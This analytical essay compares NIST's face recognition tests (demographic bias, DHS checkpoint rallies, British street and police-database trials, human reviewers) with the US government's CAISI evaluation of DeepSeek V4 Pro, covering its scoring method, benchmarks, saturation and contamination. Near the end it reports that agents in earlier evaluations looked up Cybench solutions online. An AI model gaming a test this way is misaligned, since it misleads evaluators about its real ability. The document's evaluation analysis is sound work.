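The mix of faces may have contributed to Yitu's results in April 2019, when it ranked first on visa photographs and fourth on mugshots. Visa applicants come from all over the world, whereas the mugshots show people arrested in the United States, so accuracy on Chinese faces helps less on the mugshot test. The mugshots also covered up to 17 years of ageing, which is another possible reason for the difference. The mix of faces is a poor explanation for the Chinese firms' high rankings in general, because several of them also did well on the mugshots.

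### Differences between groups in the latest results

Developers had little reason to reduce these differences before 2019. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers' main incentive in NIST's tests was to lower the overall miss rate, and planned to publish results that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. The differences had shrunk by July 2022, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, though the reduction was hard to measure.

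Many algorithms still have large differences in error rates between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a search test with eight groups, defined by sex and four regions of birth. One algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another, no group's false alarm rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

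The factor of 200 depends partly on who is in the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore has about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group as a search for an Eastern European woman. If false matches occur only within a group, the algorithm is about 60 times as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two Eastern European women. NIST also gives a 19-fold difference for West African women, but the gallery has only 10,675 of them. On the same assumption, the difference per comparison is about 50-fold, close to the East Asian figure. For this reason, NIST warns readers not to apply the table to other galleries.

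In *Face Recognition*, a June presentation to computer scientists, Grother (2026) showed results for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics had submitted in March 2023. It wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. He also used a December 2020 entry from China's CloudWalk to ask whether the most accurate algorithm was unbiased, and observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. He advised agencies to avoid algorithms with large differences between groups and to ask developers to fix them. Singal reported that the verification results of September 2026 still showed disparities.

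Defenders of the technology reply that the most accurate algorithms show only small differences in error rates between groups, and good evidence from searches supports this. In 2019 Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positives for some highly accurate search algorithms, including one from Idemia and one from NEC that was the most accurate they had tested on many measures. Search algorithms have an advantage because they can use the rest of the gallery. If a face resembles hundreds of others there, the software can treat a high score as weaker evidence of a match.

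Idemia also reported good results in verification, where the software has no gallery to use. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the company said in 2022 that its algorithm had nearly identical false match rates across groups and was the fairest of the 100 most accurate. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that Idemia again claimed to be among the fairest in August 2026, when it announced its first places in searches. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own results, but they agree with what NIST found in 2019. They show that a developer can combine high accuracy with small differences between groups, but not that accurate algorithms always have small differences, so a buyer still has to check the algorithm it wants.

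Developers can optimize for the fairness measures themselves. Grother (2022), in *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, presented them as "a target for designers". One measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. A developer can lower this ratio by reducing errors in the worst group or by increasing them in the best one, so the ratio is useful only alongside the error rates themselves.

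Small differences in error rates between groups make a ranking less sensitive to the mix of faces, but they can still matter when the leaders are close. If A in the example above were only three times as likely to confuse East Asian strangers as European ones, raising the East Asian share from 10% to 90% would increase its misses by about 29%. That is enough to change the order of the leaders on NIST's visa photographs in March 2024.

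## Tests with cameras, volunteers and police searches

NIST's tests leave out the camera that captures the face, the operator who chooses the threshold and the officer who decides whether a proposed match is right. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested some of these parts with volunteers at a mock checkpoint, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has done so with volunteers on busy streets. In both places, the systems failed more often at getting a usable picture of the face than at matching it.

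### Volunteers at a mock checkpoint

Since 2018 DHS has held scenario evaluations, called Biometric Technology Rallies, at a test facility in Maryland. Volunteers walk through a lane laid out like an airport checkpoint, and a camera system tries to take a usable picture of each person without staff operating the equipment. DHS pairs every camera with every matching algorithm. If an algorithm does well with three cameras and badly with a fourth, the fourth camera is probably the cause.

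*DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains, but masks and equality* (Biometric Update, 2022) reports that the 2021 Rally paired five cameras with ten algorithms and tested them on 601 volunteers. The systems had less than five seconds per person. On average they identified 95% of people without masks and 86% of people wearing them. About three quarters of the errors arose in taking the photograph and the rest in matching it. If the same split held for people without masks, photograph errors affected about 4% of them and matching errors about 1%, so a perfect algorithm would have raised the success rate only from 95% to 96%.

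Some of these failures leave the algorithm without a picture to analyze. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* reports that in the 2020 Rally, the system failed to take a picture more often when people wore masks, and that this affected some racial groups more than others.

In 2022 DHS made the task harder by sending people through in groups of two and four while bystanders walked past in other lanes. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports 575 volunteers, four cameras and ten algorithms, for 40 combinations. DHS had chosen six cameras, but Defense Daily reported that one vendor dropped out before installation and another during set-up, so the results cover only cameras whose makers got them running.

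| Requirement | Combinations that met it, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| More than 99% accuracy (apparently in matching alone) | 31 |
| Identify at least 95% of people with medium skin tones | About 26 |
| Reach DHS's threshold for identification overall | 17 |
| Identify at least 95% of people of every skin tone | 9 |

The figure of 31 comes from Identity Week's *DHS biometrics rally group size of people has no impact on processing*. It must exclude people the camera failed to photograph, because the best combination identified only 97% of everyone who walked through. Most combinations could therefore match nearly all the pictures they received, but fewer than half identified enough of the people who walked through. The figures by skin tone come from Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground*. Some cameras had trouble exposing dark skin correctly and,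 to a lesser extent, very light skin. Yevgeniy Sirotin, who led the testing, told reporters that the errors generally came from the cameras and that the algorithms had "improved drastically".

The Rallies also offer some evidence that algorithms that do well in NIST's tests do well on new pictures. Paravision, an American company that had been among NIST's leaders since it was called Ever AI, matched 99.8% of people with three of the four cameras in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally*. But DHS publishes its results under code names, and Paravision chose to reveal which was its own. Companies that do badly have no reason to identify themselves, so nobody can use the Rallies to check NIST's whole ranking or to compare countries.

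### Selfies and the vendor's threshold

DHS later tested software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, as a bank might when a customer opens an account by phone. *Biometric Update's DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes the data, which DHS collected from 1,633 volunteers in 2023. Each volunteer took two selfies on each of three phones, one under controlled conditions and one not. Sixteen vendors sent software, and DHS ran it offline.

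Fourteen of the 16 systems extracted a template from more than 99% of the selfies. Only six did so with the documents, partly because software often failed on rotated pictures. Twelve systems could compare a selfie with a document, but two of those wrongly rejected more than 90% of genuine pairs. The typical system wrongly rejected about 0.2%.

The most important result for anyone reading NIST's tables is that vendors often set thresholds too leniently or too strictly. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold itself, but a bank usually has to trust the vendor's setting. DHS asked vendors for an FMR of one in 10,000 and then measured the rates their settings produced. Of 14 systems, four let through at least three times as many random impostors as they should have, and five were at least three times too strict. With impostors of the same sex and race and a similar age, ten were too lenient and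 only two were in the expected range. Sirotin estimated that such impostors get through about ten times as often as random ones, so a vendor that sets its threshold on random pairs could compensate by aiming for an FMR ten times lower.

A vendor can therefore have an excellent algorithm by NIST's measure and still deliver an insecure product because it set the threshold wrong. Only one system met every DHS benchmark, and Biometric Update's *HyperVerge only selfie biometrics provider to meet all RIVTD Track 2 benchmarks* identifies it as HyperVerge's. Two others fell short only because they were stricter than DHS required.

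Selfie matching did better in a newer round. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 systems met all of DHS's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals. But an impostor can put his own face on a convincing forged document, and the face match will then be correct. DHS also tested seven products that check whether a document is genuine, and Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none was robust, so the face algorithm may be the strongest part of such a system.

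### Live cameras in London and Cardiff

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their software, NEC's NeoFace, used a strong algorithm. They asked NPL how it performed in operational settings, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts an officer if it finds a match.

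*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the trial. In July and August 2022, NPL sent about 400 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, into the crowd during five police deployments. The volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. Staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge each time, so NPL knew who should have appeared on the video and when. The real watchlist did not include the volunteers. NPL later replayed the saved video against a list of about 178,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' pictures added.

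The table gives the results for NPL's first choice of face detection settings. Mansfield scaled the false alerts down to a watchlist of 10,000, about the largest that the Metropolitan Police had used.

| Match threshold | Volunteers found | False alerts with a watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 people |
| 0.62 | 82% | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.60 (the default) | 85% | About 1 in 7,000 |
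| 0.58 | 88% | About 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.56 | 94% | About 1 in 1,500 |

NPL then let the software process London faces that were turned further from the camera or of lower quality. With the same matching algorithm and the default threshold, this raised the share of volunteers found from 85% to 89%, with about one false alert per 6,000 people. On the hottest day, in Cardiff, the cameras failed and the police put up a replacement without the usual adjustments. Recognition fell sharply until NPL changed the detection settings to accept smaller faces and faces turned further from the camera.

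The software also did worse in bigger crowds. It found 91% of volunteers when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day it found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view of them.

NPL's still photographs of the same volunteers help separate the effect of street conditions from the accuracy of the algorithm. When NPL searched for these photographs in the same large database, NeoFace ranked the right person first every time. A still search needs no threshold, so this result is not quite comparable with the live one, but only 13 of the roughly 4,000 correct matches scored below 0.653. At the live system's threshold of 0.60, the software would therefore still have found more than 99% of the people in the photographs. Nearly all of the 11%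 it missed on the street were missed because of the switch to live video, with its crowds, poor angles and limited time to process each frame.

An uncooperative person would be harder to find than these volunteers. NPL told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and it had photographed them for the watchlist within a day or two of the test. A wanted person may turn away, and the police may have only an old picture of them.

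The estimated false alert rate of one in 6,000 is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on twelve false alerts, which seven volunteers set off. An officer also cannot tell from this rate how likely an alert is to be right, because that depends on how many wanted people walk past. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, point out that an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's earlier trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches. In those years the software found about 72% of the people it should have and raised a false alert for one person in 1,000. If one passer-by in 3,000 was on the watchlist, these rates would produce about four false alerts for every correct one, close to what the reviewers found. With the 2022 rates and the same crowd, about 64% of alerts would be correct.

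In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran the same street video through a rival system from Corsight. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software found 89% of volunteers, the same share as NEC's, and raised one false alert per 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000. NEC's software would have raised nearly twice as many false alerts with a list that long. But in the original footage that means about seven false alerts for Corsight and twelve for NEC, which is too few to rank the two companies. Which system found more volunteers also depended on the street. At Piccadilly Circus, Corsight found 93% and NEC found 89%, but on Oxford Street on 7 July, Corsight found 84% and NEC found 90%.

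### Searches of the police database

British police also use software from Cognitec to search the Police National Database for the faces of unknown suspects. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the decision to have the software independently tested was made in the winter of 2023, when the government was also planning a large increase in searches.

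The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used the volunteers' still photographs from 2022 and a database of about 180,000 images. Without a threshold, Cognitec's software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) also gives results with thresholds, both for searches for people in the database and for searches for people who were not in it.

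| Match threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, white men | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

The same software can look fair or very unfair depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, no group had any false positives, but police would have missed about 8% of the people they were looking for. At 0.80, they would have missed 1%, but nearly one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database would have returned someone else's name.

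NPL also estimated who would wrongly appear as the first candidate if the people in the searches had the same demographic mix as people recently arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the wrong first candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the arrests but would make up 29% of the wrong candidates.

Wilding and Boffey reported that police forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The table makes the complaint understandable, since a stricter threshold produces fewer leads, including fewer correct ones. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its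 deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. That claim is hard to interpret without a threshold and a sample size. NPL reported that even the differences in Cognitec's false positives at a threshold of 0.85 were too small to be statistically significant with this group of volunteers. The Home Office chose an Idemia algorithm for its new national face matching service, partly on the basis of how the bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment. A buyer that tests on its own images, at the threshold it plans to use, avoids much of the guesswork in applying NIST's results.

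Even a near-perfect algorithm may find few suspects, because the success rate of police searches depends heavily on whom the police look for and what pictures they have. Police in Scotland got a positive match or lead from only 57 of 3,813 searches of the Police National Database, or 1.5%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. In the other searches, many suspects may never have been in custody, in which case the database would have had no picture of them. Others may have appeared only in pictures too poor to match. NPL's test did not cover such pictures, because its photographers usually took a second picture if the first was blurred.

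### The person who checks the match

Police forces often answer concerns about false matches by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. In a DHS-funded study, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection this gives. For each of four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy, they picked pairs of strangers whom the algorithm would wrongly match at a given threshold. Then 801 untrained people each looked at twelve pairs of high-quality photographs, nine of strangers and three of the same person, and judged whether the faces matched.

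At the loosest settings, where an algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest settings, between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. Strangers whom a strict algorithm confuses look very much alike, so people confuse them too. A strict threshold is still safer overall, because about 40 times fewer false matches get past both the algorithm and the reviewers. The algorithm's false matches fall a hundredfold between the loosest and strictest settings, while the share that reviewers accept rises two and a half times.

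Reviewers also caught a larger share of some algorithms' mistakes than of others'. At the strictest settings, the published statistics imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% from another. NIST tests algorithms without human reviewers, so its tests cannot detect this difference. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider it when they choose software. That seems sensible where an officer reviews every match, but each algorithm supplied only three pairs of strangers at each setting, so the evidence is limited.

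A reviewer can also reject a correct match. The volunteers recognized only 67% of the genuine pairs. The researchers had deliberately chosen the genuine pairs with the lowest scores, and seeing so many strangers may have made the volunteers quick to answer "different". Reviewers probably recognize more genuine pairs in ordinary work. Also, nobody told the volunteers what the algorithm had decided, and an officer who knows that the software has proposed a match may be less willing to reject it.

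People reviewing face matches are much less accurate when a picture has low resolution. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, showed participants pairs of mugshots, one of them at reduced resolution. When the reduced picture had ten pixels between the eyes, participants were right 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 77%. At five pixels, they were right only 35.9% of the time and still about 71% confident. By comparison, NPL's still photographs had around 200 pixels between the eyes.

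The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 shows how these weaknesses can combine. Merino and colleagues reconstruct the case from court documents. Police took three stills from surveillance video of a theft. An assessment rated the stills as poor quality, but the Michigan State Police searched for a match among about 49 million driver's license, identity card and arrest photographs. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. ROC's algorithm, from about 2018, ranked an expired license photograph of Williams ninth but did not return his current one, which was also in the database. NEC's algorithm, from 2011, returned neither photograph. An analyst picked Williams out of the candidates, and Detroit police arrested him.

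The search had no threshold, so each algorithm would have returned 243 faces whether or not the thief was in the database. NIST's rank-based miss rate does not count the wrong faces returned when the person sought is not in the database. A careful analyst could have noticed that Williams's current photograph was absent, which was a reason to doubt the match.

Merino and colleagues count at least seven known wrongful arrests that followed face recognition searches. Police in these cases often skipped ordinary steps such as checking an alibi. The count can't be turned into an error rate, since nobody knows how many searches led to arrests or how many mistakes were never discovered. But the cases show that an algorithm's low error rate does not protect a suspect when police treat a candidate match as an identification.

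### Whether NIST's photographs are too clean

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, argue that police and companies justify face recognition with test scores that don't reflect how it is used. They say the benchmarks' images are too clean, their datasets are too small, and the people in them don't represent the people the technology will be used on.

Canmetin and colleagues are largely right about street cameras. NPL collected its live video on bright, sunny days, so even that trial leaves out the rainy street they use as an example. NIST has done some work on video, including its 2017 Face in Video Evaluation of people who were not posing for the camera. In that year's prize challenge, even Yitu's winning algorithm missed a fifth of the people on video. But NIST's continuing rankings are based on still photographs. Brendan Klare of ROC, a company that would like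 to sell for harder uses, asked NIST to add the video test to those rankings. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, also noted that no continuing test compared selfies with identity documents, although banks and government agencies rely on such checks.

The objection is too sweeping as a description of NIST's still images, though, because Canmetin and colleagues mention the mugshots and webcam pictures but not NIST's other sets, such as the profile views. The best algorithms have improved most on the difficult sets. Klare compared the ten best recent verification algorithms with the ten best that were more than three years old. The two groups had similar error rates on mugshots, but on faces turned more than 45 degrees the recent group's error rate was less than a third of the older group's. Given a profile view, several algorithms ranked the right person first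 among 1.6 million about 95% of the time. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that in tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency, images with poor quality scores sometimes matched anyway. Software can now match many pictures that it would have failed to match a few years ago, as long as enough of the face is visible.

The objection about gallery size applies to fewer uses. Live systems in Britain search watchlists of a thousand to perhaps 18,000 people, far fewer than the 12 million in NIST's gallery. The Police National Database is not much larger than that gallery. Canmetin and colleagues' objection is stronger for services that search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. If the rank-one miss rate of Microsoft's 2018 algorithm kept growing with the gallery as it did in NIST's test, it would rise from 0.45% at 12 million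 faces to about 0.8% at 300 million. That would still be a good result for a detective with a clear photograph, but an automatic alarm would need a threshold about 25 times stricter than for 12 million faces and would miss many more people.

Their best example of poor representation is children. NPL's volunteers included few people under 18 and none under 12. The police cadets who made up the youngest group all came on the busiest day, so NPL could not tell how much of their lower recognition rate was due to age and how much to height and the crowd. A police force that expects to scan many schoolchildren therefore has little evidence of how well the system would recognise them.

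A high NIST ranking is good evidence that an algorithm will match clear photographs of people like those in the test, provided that the operator sets the threshold properly. It is weak evidence of how many people a street camera will recognize, particularly if they don't want to be recognized, and it doesn't measure how well an officer reviews the result. The narrow gaps at the top of the table therefore matter little when comparing countries' police or border systems. Those gaps can be as small as a hundredth of a percentage point, whereas recognition fell by six points on a crowded pavement in London or Cardiff.

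## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

NIST tests language models partly to compare countries, which is not why it set up its face recognition tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the language model testing. NIST says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed the center out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The center's duties include assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems and the state of international competition, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the longer name the center had adopted by October 2026.

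CAISI's first report on Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three models from DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than the best DeepSeek model. In December CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had been the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Kimi scored 93% on one set of mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92%. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, Kimi solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

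On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. In DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 looked about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were both about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two assessments differ by six months, mostly because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests.

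### From test results to a single score

CAISI's score comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students by their answers to exam questions of different difficulty. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

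A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The fit gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to the benchmarks within each domain. CAISI then converted the abilities to a points scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, gives this figure and explains the method more fully. The scale's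 zero is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the May table, has 1,260 points and V4 has 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times V4's. (In May CAISI described the scale as threefold per 200 points, a rounded figure that would give 12.5.) Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

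How many more tasks GPT-5.5 solves depends on how hard they are for V4, so it does not necessarily solve 14 times as many.

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance, at 14 times the odds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

CAISI chose this version of the theory because it was simple and predicted results well. It gives each model a single ability, and so assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. If every model attempts the same tasks, a model's score therefore depends only on how many it solves, not on which ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, calls this the sufficiency of sum scores. The chapter also lists multidimensionality as a caveat, and V4 is a good example, because a single number hides that it was about as good as Opus 4.6 at mathematics and science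 but much worse at cybersecurity.

In some tests the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. For these, CAISI gave every model the same control program and the same budget, which it counts in weighted tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Each token that the model writes counts in full. New input counts at 23%, and all input, including text that the agent sends again at every step, counts at a further 2%. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens, read 500,000 new ones and sent 10 million in total would use

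200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000

weighted tokens. That is slightly over the limit of 500,000 that CAISI set for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A common budget keeps a developer from buying a better score with more computing. But it costs a model more if that model needs many steps to reach its best answer, and CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified do tend to be lower than other testers'.

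### From points to months

CAISI converts points into months by plotting the estimated ability of each country's frontier models against their release dates. A model counts as frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of any earlier model from the same country. In the July report, CAISI fitted straight lines to these models, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that worked through a problem in steps before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two countries' results, which is how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. GPT-5 was about as good as V4 and about eight months older.

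A lag in months and a gap in points can change independently. If GPT-5 had about 800 points, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months before CAISI's report, or 58 a month. At that rate, V4's margin of error is only about plus or minus half a month. But progress was uneven: Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 999, so the frontier may have gained about 200 points in the first six months and 260 in the next two or three. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by a factor of three in odds and GPT-5.5 by a factor of fourteen. Because V4 was level with GPT-5, measuring the lag from GPT-5's release date would have given eight months with or without GPT-5.5.

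The lag is how long ago American companies released a model as capable as V4. DeepSeek may need more or less time than that to match GPT-5.5.

### The nine benchmarks

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, except for PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose scores also include credit for partial success.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
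|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
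| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

CAISI describes two of the benchmarks it used, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, as held out and uncontaminated. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its semi-private set is less secure than NIST's face photographs because, according to CAISI, a limited number of outside parties may have seen the tasks.

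CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 hard hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. In July CAISI described it as public, so it is not held out. It belongs with the other two only because DeepSeek did not feature it in its technical report. V4's score of 32% is partly an estimate. CAISI ran V4 on some of the challenges and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest, which assumes that the same challenges are hard for V4 as for other models. In July CAISI gave a margin of error for every other model on this benchmark but none for V4.

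Even a private test is more exposed to American companies than to Chinese ones. CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers, but it uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks pass through computers that CAISI does not control. There is no evidence that either company has trained on the tasks, but CAISI has to trust them not to. NIST's face recognition test does not require that trust, because NIST runs every vendor's software on its own machines.

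Three of the nine benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, carry half the weight in V4's score, because CAISI weights the five domains equally and V4 took only one test each in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by about 20 percentage points, and about 18 of those points come from the three tests. Opus 4.6 leads V4 by about 8 points, all from the same three tests. On the other six benchmarks, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, so CAISI's results on those six support DeepSeek's claim to have matched Opus 4.6.

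V4 also scored higher than GPT-5 on every public benchmark for which CAISI published scores for both. In the December report, GPT-5 scored 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA-Diamond, and 92% on both OTIS-AIME and SMT. The comparison is rough because CAISI may have changed its settings since, but it suggests that V4 was ahead of GPT-5 on the public tests and behind it on at least some of the others, and that "eight months" is an average of the two.

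### Saturation, contamination and skill

GPT-5.5 led V4 by an average of 4 points on the six public benchmarks in the lower-gap group and by 35 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Most of this contrast would appear even if no model had ever seen a test task, because a model can't lead by 35 points on a test where its rival scores 96%. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests.

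Odds allow a fairer comparison. On the three benchmarks with large gaps, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 5.1, 4.5 and 4.4 times V4's, with a geometric mean of about 4.7. The next table shows how far ahead GPT-5.5 would have been on the six public benchmarks with the same advantage in odds. It uses the more precise scores CAISI published in July.

| Benchmark | Actual gap in points | Ratio of odds | Gap in points if the ratio were 4.7 |
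|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 7.4 | 1.5 | 19.3 |
| FrontierScience | 5.5 | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.1 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 2.9 | Undefined, as GPT-5.5 made no errors | 2.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | | 9.1 |

If GPT-5.5 had kept exactly the same advantage in odds, its lead would still have shrunk from 35 points to 9 because V4's scores on the public tests were already high. By this calculation, saturation accounts for about 26 of the 31 points by which the two averages differ. Saturation alone is enough to explain the mathematics results.

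Most of the remaining 5 points come from SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience. V4 scored only 74% on each, so GPT-5.5 had room for a large lead but did not get one. This may be partly because some tasks have faulty answers or are too hard for any current model, which can make a benchmark saturate below 100%. On SWE-Bench Verified, the best score in the July report was 89.6%, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If 90% were the highest possible score, GPT-5.5's odds on the solvable tasks would be 2.0 times V4's instead of 1.5, which is still well below 4.7.

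The mix of easy and hard tasks matters too. Suppose V4 has a 95% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 5% chance on each task in the other half, so that it scores 50%. A model with 14 times V4's odds on every task would solve 99.6% of the easy half and 43% of the hard half, and score 71%. Its odds for the whole benchmark would be only 2.5 times V4's. This is how CAISI can estimate a ratio of 14 for single tasks although no ratio in the table comes close to it. SWE-Bench Verified could also hide a large difference in ability if most of its tasks were either very easy or nearly impossible for both models. CAISI could check this from the results of individual tasks, which it has not published.

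Contamination would explain the rest if it had raised V4's public scores more than GPT-5.5's. The closest check is in software engineering, where SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is private. If V4 were as far behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified as on PortBench, it would have scored about 48% instead of 74%, so contamination would have to have added about 25 points. That is harder to believe because OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored almost the same as V4 on both tests, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. Either contamination helped both companies' models by about the same amount, or SWE-Bench Verified is worse than PortBench at separating strong models from weaker ones. The second seems more likely, though some contamination on both sides is quite possible.

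A model can also look up public answers that were not in its training data. NIST reported that some agents in earlier CAISI evaluations found solutions to Cybench challenges online. SWE-Bench Verified carried a similar risk because CAISI gave agents internet access to install software, and newer versions of the code already contained the fixes.

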